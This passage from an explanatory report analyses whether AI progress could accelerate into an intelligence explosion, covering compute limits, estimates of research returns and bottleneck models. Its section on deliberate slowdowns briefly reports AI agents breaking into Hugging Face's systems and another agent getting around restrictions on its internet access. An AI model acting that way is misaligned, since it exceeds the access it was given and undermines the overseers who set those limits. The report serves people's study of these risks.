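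Memory chips are scarce too. AI processors need stacks of fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Micron says this memory takes about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it for AI leaves less supply for phones and laptops. A new factory takes several years to build. The cost of renting AI chips had been falling by about 30% a year, according to Todd, but rose by 30% in about four months in early 2026. That suggests demand had exceeded supply, though higher prices also give manufacturers a reason to expand.

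None of these limits means growth must stop soon. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 400 times as large as Grok 4's and implies roughly threefold growth a year, which is slower than the recent four- to fivefold rate but still very fast.

### Deliberate slowdowns

In 2026, AI companies also began to delay or stop some training and releases for safety reasons. In August, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company paused further tool-use training of its most capable models. Live Science reports that it also abandoned the planned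 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that such a slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

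These pauses were too short to appear in the public trends. At 14 points a year, two weeks without progress would leave the ECI about half a point lower, while the uncertainty in a single model's score is around six points. By November, OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies can also keep building data centres during a pause in training, then make up some of the lost time with more computation. A slowdown that limited the growth of inputs for years would have a larger and more lasting effect.

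Public trends may also understate the pace inside AI companies. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress, counting unreleased models, is about twice as fast as it was in 2024 and 2025.

### If input growth halved

If the growth rate of computation halved permanently, so that computation took twice as long to double, it would grow about 2.1-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. According to the growth model, the rate of progress would eventually halve too, whatever the value of r.

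It would take time to fall that far. Growth in the size of training runs would slow immediately, but better methods depend on cumulative research effort, which would keep growing quickly for a while because recent effort is so large compared with all earlier effort. The table assumes, for illustration, that larger runs and better methods each contribute 7 of the ECI's 14 points a year, that research effort grows in line with computation, and that no research is duplicated.

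| Time since input growth halved | From larger runs | From better methods | Total points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Immediately after | 3.5 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| 1 year | 3.5 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| 2 years | 3.5 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Long run | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

At half the present pace, the time horizon that METR measures would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. A horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would then grow to about 400 hours, or ten weeks of work, after two years. At the present pace, it would grow to about 4,000 hours, or two years of work, over the same period.

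The calculation assumes that only input growth changes, which was not true in 2024. The time horizon began to grow much faster that year because companies had found a new way to use computation. Their computing costs rose no faster than before, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Another such method could hide a slowdown in inputs for a year or two. Running out of room to expand reinforcement learning could slow progress even if computation kept growing at its present rate.

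## Whether AI research has diminishing returns

AI companies have raised their research effort so quickly that progress could have sped up even while each researcher and each chip achieved less. The growth model offers a way to check whether this happened. When the model is applied to AI, *A* usually stands for the quality of the software, meaning everything in an AI system except the hardware: the layout of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the tools and instructions that developers add to a finished model. Larger training runs and faster chips also improve AI, but they don't count as better software. The returns parameter r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

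AI researchers have used up some easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of discoveries that can't be repeated, which are removing duplicated text from training data collected on the web and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Lambert (2026), a practitioner, writes in *Lossy self-improvement* that the last gains in post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training) take most of the effort. But every field has examples like these, including chips, which kept improving for decades. To work out how much harder AI research has become, we need to measure both how much the software has improved and how much effort went into improving it.

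### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a fixed test score and tracking how the least computation used to reach it falls over time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects many such measurements. OpenAI found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. For translation it halved every four to six months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, though these figures are rougher and cover shorter periods.

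In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Software therefore became about 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. At that rate, a 2023 model would predict text as well as a 2021 model that used eight times the computation. Because two language models rarely have exactly the same score, they made this estimate by fitting a scaling law that also takes account of when each model appeared.

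This estimate leaves out most improvements that developers make after the main training. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such improvement often helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation, at least on particular kinds of task. It also cites the price of using a model of fixed quality, which halved every 3.6 months from late 2021, though cheaper chips and lower profit margins caused part of that fall. As a compromise, Forethought estimates a halving every six months, or a fourfold gain a year.

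Newer estimates tend to be higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and others used the statistical method behind the ECI to compare models that had never been run on the same tests, and found somewhat faster gains than earlier work had. Also in 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested that "catch-up" progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year.

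Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a score that an earlier model reached. Developers who are catching up have advantages that the first developer lacked. They know that the goal is achievable, they can train on answers from the leading model, and they can concentrate on the abilities that the test measures. The 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices described in the last section also measures catch-up progress. Such figures are a good guide to how soon a capability becomes cheap, but they probably overstate how much software improvements help researchers reach new capabilities.

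Earlier work implied that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with important innovations removed and found that those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the published literature still left the total below a hundredfold. Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so it is barely detectable in experiments on small models.

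Suppose a new design needs as much computation as the old one in a small model, but only a tenth as much in a model a thousand times larger. A laboratory with small computers would measure no progress, while one with large computers would measure a tenfold gain. Growth in computing power therefore produced part of what researchers measured as better software. For small models, a gain of less than a hundredfold in eleven years averages at most about 1.5-fold a year.

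### Estimates of r for software

Researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, have estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing efficiency gains with growth in research effort. Forethought gives their central estimates.

| Software | r |
|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
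| Chess engines | 0.8 |

SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Any positive, finite r means that β is above zero, so returns diminish in all five cases, but at very different rates. With an r of 3.5, each doubling of efficiency takes about 22% more effort than the last, and with an r of 0.8 it takes about 138% more.

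Image recognition is the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its r is uncertain, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. Even that range is based on the assumption that the number of researchers is a good measure of effort. If the average researcher became less able as the field grew, the true r is higher. The estimate also concerns the computation needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company could run depends on the computation needed to use one. According to Forethought, preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition.

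Forethought also makes a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. On large problems, the median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of around 4. Forethought acknowledges that this is weak evidence. Most programmers never try to invent a faster algorithm, so their number is a poor measure of the effort that went into finding one. The median is also fragile, because close to half of the families hardly improved at all and most of the others improved by more than 25% a year. If slightly more families had stagnated, the median, and with it r, would have been close to zero.

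Forethought adjusts the estimate for image recognition upward for two reasons. Better training methods and better post-training multiply each other's benefits, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities as well as lower costs might raise it by up to another factor of two. Forethought's overall guess is that r is about 1 to 4.

The adjustment for new abilities is the harder one to check. Forethought counts an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to the AI's intellectual output as doubling its efficiency would. This definition is sensible, but nobody has measured software progress this way. Leaving ability out would also be a mistake. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models based on efficiency describe a growing number of AI workers and leave out any gain in how intelligent each one is.

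These papers also do not all define r the same way. Ord uses 1 + λ − β, while this report uses λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5 by Ord's definition and 2 by this report's. Both versions exceed 1 in the same cases, but their values are otherwise not comparable.

### Counting computation as effort

Counting only people can make AI research look more productive than it is, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The effect on r can be very large. If efficiency triples each year while research staff grows by 30%, efficiency goes through 1.58 doublings and staff through 0.38 of a doubling, so counting only staff gives an r of 1.58/0.38, or about 4.2.

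If the computation used for experiments grew fourfold a year over the same period, it doubled twice a year. If staff and computation each make up half of research effort, effort grew by the average of 0.38 and 2, or 1.19 doublings a year. Efficiency still tripled each year, so r falls to about 1.3 only because effort is measured differently.

Computation's real share of research effort is unknown. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies lack computing power for experiments more than they lack researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme might go five times faster with ten times the computation. Taken literally, and ignoring duplication, this implies a share of about 70%, since 10^0.7 is roughly 5. One researcher's guess is weak evidence, but it bears directly on computation's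 share.

The next table shows r for several rates of efficiency growth and three ways of counting effort. Staff is still assumed to grow 30% a year and computation fourfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, people only | r, computation as half of effort | r, computation as 70% of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (upper limit for small models) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.8-fold (slow end of Ho's interval) | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
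| 3-fold (the example above) | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of Ho's interval) | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 60-fold (Scher's catch-up figure) | 15.6 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

If people are the only research input counted, r is above 1 at every rate. If computation is counted too, whether r is above 1 depends on which measure of efficiency is right. This matters because once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

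A fixed stock of chips would also lower the returns to adding researchers. In the example where staff and computation each make up half of effort, only half could grow if computation were fixed. Each doubling of cumulative work by researchers, human or AI, would then produce roughly 0.7 doublings of efficiency instead of 1.3.

Forethought takes this problem seriously and offers several replies. One is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. This is true, but it was also true in the past, so the historical record already includes the benefit. Adding it again to an estimate based on that record would count it twice. The reply works only if future experiments can stay small, unlike past experiments, which grew along with the largest models.

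Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Some research, such as work on prompts and the tools around a model, also needs fewer large experiments. Having many AI researchers could help too, because they could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

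Forethought also argues that returns could diminish faster than the historical figures suggest. Each increase in computing power let researchers try methods that nobody had been able to test at that scale, which may have given them a new set of easy gains each time. The transformer, for example, had only a small advantage until models became large. With a fixed stock of chips, no new set of easy gains would appear. Forethought lowers its estimate of r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when hardware is constant.

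Computation should therefore count as a substantial part of research effort, and estimates of r based on headcount alone are probably too high. The size of the overestimate depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

### What rising costs imply

In their post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas study how much AI progress has cost in research spending, which can pay for both people and computation (summarised in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of AI that improves itself, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

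The conclusion has some merit, since an explosion would be much easier if ideas were not getting harder to find at all. But rising costs alone can't show whether r is above or below 1. Suppose one doubling of software quality costs $1 billion, the next $1.5 billion and the one after that $2.25 billion. Each doubling costs 50% more than the last, so r is about 1.7. If the cost tripled each time, r would be about 0.6. The cost per doubling would rise steeply in both cases, and only the rate of increase would distinguish them. Chip research also became steadily more expensive, even though its r was around 5.

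AI companies pay for larger training runs as well as research, and a larger run costs more even if ideas are no harder to find. A study that counts the cost of these runs as research spending will overstate how quickly research is getting harder, unless it also counts the extra capability the larger runs bring.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general argument from diminishing returns, in response to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Thorstad objects that this requires improvement to stay rapid over many generations of machines, until AI is far more intelligent than people, whereas in most fields each improvement takes more work than the last. A better machine may well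 design a better successor, but if each gain is smaller than the one before, the process fades out. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess.

The usual reply is that diminishing returns need not mean an r below 1. Better AI adds to research effort while the next improvement gets harder, and r is above 1 if effort grows faster than difficulty. If each doubling of software takes 50% more work than the last but also doubles the work AI researchers can do, the next doubling takes only 75% as long. Thorstad's observation about most fields shows that research gets harder, but not that it gets harder fast enough to put r below 1. Whether chess performance shows diminishing returns also depends on the unit, because a steady gain in rating points is a steady percentage gain in the odds of winning.

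Thorstad has a stronger point when he asks how long rapid improvement could last. An r above 1 today might fall below 1 next year. Forethought accepts that r must eventually reach zero, because a fixed stock of hardware can presumably support only so much intelligence. But it sees no reason for this limit to be just above human ability. Humans were just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. Companies will also probably train advanced AI with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which leaves a lot of room for greater efficiency.

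The value of r can fall long before a technology reaches its limit. Record corn yields are several times the American average, so corn is still far from its limit, but its r is already only about 0.2. Historical estimates of r for AI cover the field's recent, very productive years and might not hold for much more advanced systems.

### Why the estimates don't settle whether r exceeds 1

Every estimate so far has found diminishing returns, but the estimates differ on whether r exceeds 1, and more recent work has not settled this. The newest estimate, by Tadepalli, divides software progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computation on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. The usual growth model ignores this distinction, so it implies that enough first-year computer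 science students could do better research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and assumes that extra copies of an AI can't make up for the tasks it can't do.

He then estimates a separate rate of return for each part. Efficiency returns measure how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, much like r. Capability returns measure how quickly research raises the ceiling imposed by tasks that only people can do, and he derives them from METR's time horizons. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). In his model, AI progress keeps accelerating with fixed hardware and human staff only if both are above 1. This happened in 49% of his simulations.

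Tadepalli's model covers only the computation used to run AI researchers, not the computation they need for experiments and for training new models, so that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His analysis is more useful for showing where the uncertainty comes from. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. No simulation with an efficiency rate in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

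Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the process by which AI improves itself would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks returns diminish at every step of that process, though he stresses that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam gives a reason why an r measured from human research might be too high for AI researchers. Experiments suggest that running more AI agents in parallel can solve problems faster but does very little to help them solve harder ones. In the growth model, this would mean more duplication and a lower λ. If human research had a λ of 0.75 and a β of 0.5, r would be 1.5. If copies of the same AI model had a λ of only 0.4, r would fall to 0.8, even though ideas were no harder to find. This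 is a serious concern, because copies of one model probably think more alike than a group of people do. But Naam acknowledges that few experiments have tested this, and better ways of dividing the work could raise λ again.

Wu (2026) is more cautious in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Her rough calculation suggests that AI does not yet contribute enough to its own development to sustain an acceleration, but that its contribution is growing. She also warns that AI could get better at the benchmarks used to test AI research without improving as much at other valuable work, in which case efficiency gains on those benchmarks would exaggerate how much the software had improved.

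AI companies have much of the information that could narrow these ranges, and Wu lists quantities they could measure and share. Knowing how they divide their computing power between experiments and final training runs would help show how much of the growth in effort came from computation. A better test would be to train models with old and new methods at several scales, from small to very large. If the new methods saved as much computation in small models as in large ones, the gains would come mostly from ideas, and r could stay high with a fixed stock of chips. If the savings appeared only in the largest models, as they did with the transformer, software progress would probably slow soon after computing power stopped growing.

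## What changes when AI does AI research

In the fields covered so far, people did the research, and their number depended mainly on budgets, wages and birth rates. Developing better corn, for example, did not increase the number of corn breeders. If AI systems do AI research, however, each improvement in AI also adds to the effort that goes into the next one. This research feedback would become an intelligence explosion if it were strong enough for progress to keep accelerating.

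### The condition for acceleration

Adding research feedback to the growth model takes one change. In the original equation, the growth rate of *A* is δ · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β), where *R* is research effort. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Ord shows that the equation then reduces to

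growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ−β)

Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1), and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes no duplication (λ = 1) and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
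| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| First ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. AI does all the research in all three columns, so full automation alone doesn't produce an explosion.

At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months in total. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects infinite growth. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then, though possibly after very large gains.

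In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

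The result depends heavily on the assumption that r stays constant. If no research effort is duplicated, a tenfold rise in pace requires software to become about 130 times as efficient when r is 1.9, and a million times as efficient when r is 1.2. Nobody has measured r over efficiency gains that large with the stock of chips held fixed.

The condition is also stricter while people still do some of the research. Take β = 0.5 again, so that each doubling of efficiency makes a given amount of effort 29% less productive. If AI supplies a quarter of the effort, doubling its efficiency raises total effort by only 25%, and progress slows to 88% of its previous pace unless companies hire more people. If AI supplies three quarters, total effort rises by 75% and progress speeds up by 24%. As a general rule, progress accelerates if

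r × (doublings of effort per doubling of the technology) > 1

This rule explains why earlier technologies that helped with their own development didn't improve at an accelerating rate. Forethought's example is the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier that must have saved some time for the engineers who designed the next one. If copying documents was 1% of their work, r would have had to be about 100 for progress in photocopiers to accelerate. The microscopes and particle accelerators in From the New World's argument also did only part of the work in their fields. AI could be different because its share of the work can keep growing, possibly until it reaches 100%.

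### When more people meant more ideas

The nearest historical precedent is the feedback between population and technology, in which each helped the other grow. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993 and found that, over the very long run, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. If that holds exactly, each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Modern population figures fit this rule for a while. The world had about one billion people in 1804, two billion in 1927 and four billion in 1974, so one doubling took 123 years and the next took 47. Under the rule, the population would have reached eight billion before 2000, but it didn't get there until 2022 because birth rates had fallen.

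Kremer also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which together had the most people, also had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. This fits the idea that larger populations invent more, although the regions also differed in crops, animals and climate.

In 2020, David Roodman fitted a similar model, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. His central projection reached infinity in 2047. He took this as a sign that growth can be unstable, not as a literal forecast. Output in recent decades had already grown more slowly than the model implied.

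Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, objected that the data can't support such a smooth curve. Most figures for world population and output before about 1500 are educated guesses from scattered evidence, and assuming steady change between two guesses produces a smooth series whatever really happened. Garfinkel argued that the data could fit a different history just as well, in which growth was roughly steady for long periods and jumped when people took up farming and later industry.

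He is right that the ancient figures are too weak to establish a law of acceleration. But the loop doesn't depend on the exact shape of the growth curve. Growth was far faster in 1900 than in 1500, plausibly in part because a larger population had more inventors. The case for an AI explosion doesn't depend on the ancient data either, because r for AI has to be estimated from AI's own record.

The population loop could accelerate with a lower r than AI would need, because in a farming society extra people also grow extra food. If a third of farm output is due to land, which is fixed, a doubling of productivity lets the population grow eightfold before income per person falls back to its old level. That is three doublings of people for one doubling of productivity, so the loop accelerates if r is above one third. The r of the whole American economy, about 0.3, is just below that threshold.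 AI on a fixed stock of chips gets only one doubling of effort for each doubling of efficiency, so it needs an r above 1. That requirement would be easier to meet if companies spent the profits from better AI on more chips.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

The AI version of the loop could break in a different place, because extra AI researchers are useful only for work that AI can do. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI comes to do 80% of the work in no time at all. If nothing can speed up the rest, the project still takes 20 days. Research goes five times faster and no more, however clever the AI becomes. The general formula is the one Amdahl used for parallel computers:

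speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

AI that does 95% of research work ten times faster than people speeds up research more than AI that does 80% of the work instantly.

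Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies in 2019. If production requires many different tasks and none can fully replace another, the tasks that improve slowly eventually limit growth. According to Tadepalli, this is why they made full automation the condition for explosive growth.

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a single research field using three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Bottleneck strength determines which average the model uses to combine the tasks. With no bottlenecks, progress depends on the ordinary average of how well each task goes, so an enormous gain on one task raises overall progress enormously. With strong bottlenecks, progress depends on the harmonic mean, which the lowest values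 dominate. If two tasks both start at 1 and one of them rises to infinity, their harmonic mean rises only to 2.

Jones thinks the harmonic mean is about right for a typical field. He cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, though that study looked at differences between people on a team, not at machines. He also points out that a computer can take a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but his own field, economics, hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

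His calculations start from a field that spends a third of its research budget on machines and other non-labour inputs. If those became infinitely productive, progress would speed up only 2.25 times. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, the limit would rise to 4 times, and if it took over 90% of them, to 225 times. Even infinitely intelligent AI could not speed up progress tenfold until it could do about half of the human tasks.

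These limits are higher than the ones in the table because Jones assumes a laboratory can move its budget between tasks. In the 80% case, AI does most tasks for free, so the laboratory can spend all its money on the remaining 20% and give each of those tasks five times the staff. If five times the staff finishes them five times faster, research overall goes 25 times faster instead of 5. Whether 5 or 25 is the better estimate depends on how much extra staff can speed up the remaining work. They can interview more patients in a week, but they can't make a one-year drug trial finish sooner.

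### Whether labour can replace experiments

Computing power for experiments is the input most likely to be the bottleneck in AI research. Experiments matter most if companies can't replace them with more thought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Wu and colleagues, also lists three other possible bottlenecks: human labour, computing power to run AI researchers, and computing power to train new models.

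Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labor and compute can replace each other, using the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative prices change. A value of 0 means the inputs must be used in a fixed ratio, such as one driver per taxi. Above 1, each input can largely replace the other. Below 1, a fixed supply of one input limits output, no matter how much of the other is added.

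In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition of r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, even with unlimited AI researchers. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then also produce an explosion.

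Two versions of the economic model gave opposite answers. The first measures computing power directly. Between 2014 and 2024, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour and computation could replace each other. The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

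Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they had to guess how much computation went into research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The data therefore can't show how companies respond when that number changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

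The first version has better data, but it doesn't account for the growth of the largest models. If a method has to work in those models, an experiment of a fixed size becomes less informative each year as they grow. On a fixed stock of chips, the largest models would grow more slowly, which would make this problem less severe than it was between 2014 and 2024. A direct test would give research teams different amounts of labour and computation and compare their results, which would provide much better evidence than company accounts.

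### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers both research feedback and tasks that only people can do. Most models of an AI explosion begin after AI has taken over all research. Tadepalli's model allows for some human-only work at every stage, and he examines whether that share shrinks fast enough for an explosion.

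An explosion in his model requires both efficiency returns and capability returns above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double efficiency. It must also more than double the maximum amount of research the company could do with unlimited AI workers, which is capped because some tasks can only be done by humans.

Efficiency alone isn't enough. If AI can do 80% of research tasks, running a billion copies instead of a million hardly helps, because people are still doing the other 20% at their old speed. Greater capability alone isn't enough either. If a company's chips can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, and AI learns to do more kinds of task, the same 1,000 are spread over more work, and total effort can never exceed those 1,000 plus the human staff.

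Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizons. He looks at how long METR's test tasks take people and infers that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If half of research is human-only today, that share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. He assumes bottlenecks slightly weaker than those in Jones's examples, so halving the human-only share raises the ceiling about sixfold.

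In his central estimate, doubling cumulative research effort cuts the share of tasks only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling elevenfold, far more than the required doubling. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold and was the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations. If he is right, slow growth in the number of AI researchers a chip can run is more likely to prevent an explosion than tasks that AI can't do.

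However, the capability estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, and that research consists of tasks like METR's, which are tidier than most real work. Choosing between two research directions may take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be among the last things AI learns to do well. On the other hand, Tadepalli's model doesn't separately account for AI becoming a better judge of research directions than any person, which some forecasters expect to matter a great deal. The model also omits experiments, so his result doesn't answer the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

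### Work in parallel and work in sequence

All these models depend on an assumption about how much faster research goes when a company runs more AI researchers at once. Naam argued in October 2026 that the usual assumptions are far too high. In Forethought's illustration, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues, by his account, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, as if extra researchers made one another more productive.

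Naam objects that extra agents add speed, but their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, but the number of agents doesn't show how much the last 9,000 contributed.

The number of agents needed to double output depends heavily on how quickly the gains from adding agents shrink. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows with the square root of their number, but 1,024 times as many if it grows with the tenth root. Naam reads the clearest experiments with larger teams as showing returns that are logarithmic or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents would add at most a fixed amount of output.

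If research output grew only with the logarithm of the number of AI agents, no feedback loop could keep accelerating while ideas get harder to find. Going from 10 agents to 100 would double output, but going from one million to ten million would add only 17%. If that second increase came from a tenfold rise in efficiency, a β of 0.5 would also make each unit of research effort about 68% less productive. Progress would slow sharply, even though β = 0.5 gives a rapid explosion in the first table of this section.

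The few experiments he relies on involve the hardest problems, but a lot of AI research consists of separate, easier jobs, such as testing hundreds of small changes to a training method. Parallel agents should be much more useful for those jobs. The argument is therefore stronger against the prospect of a long chain of conceptual breakthroughs than against that of a period of rapid but ordinary improvement.

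In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) reaches a related conclusion without relying on those experiments. He observes that standard growth models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at once. With λ = 0.75, for example, a million times the effort would make research about 32,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take 17 minutes. In practice, an improvement has to be made and tested before anyone can build on it. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, which couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers joined the team.

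He concludes that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can do useful work together. Better tools, such as simulators that allow many tests at once or software that coordinates agents, can raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may bring faster growth but no lasting acceleration.

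A new copy of an AI agent starts with everything the other copies know, and all of them can read the same experiment logs. The number of researchers who can usefully work on a problem at once could therefore jump when AI replaces human researchers. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving teams of different sizes a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping.

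There is little historical evidence about what happens when a research workforce outgrows its methods of coordination, because human research teams usually grew slowly enough for those methods to keep up. Chan and colleagues expect that once AI research is fully automated, efficiency gains at today's rate would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

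Ord adds that even with perfect coordination, each round of improvement takes some minimum time, which he calls the generation time. Each AI system has to be built before it can help design the next one. In the earlier table, the sixth doubling at r = 2 would take about two months, but Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Companies can shorten a round by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but the round will still take some time.

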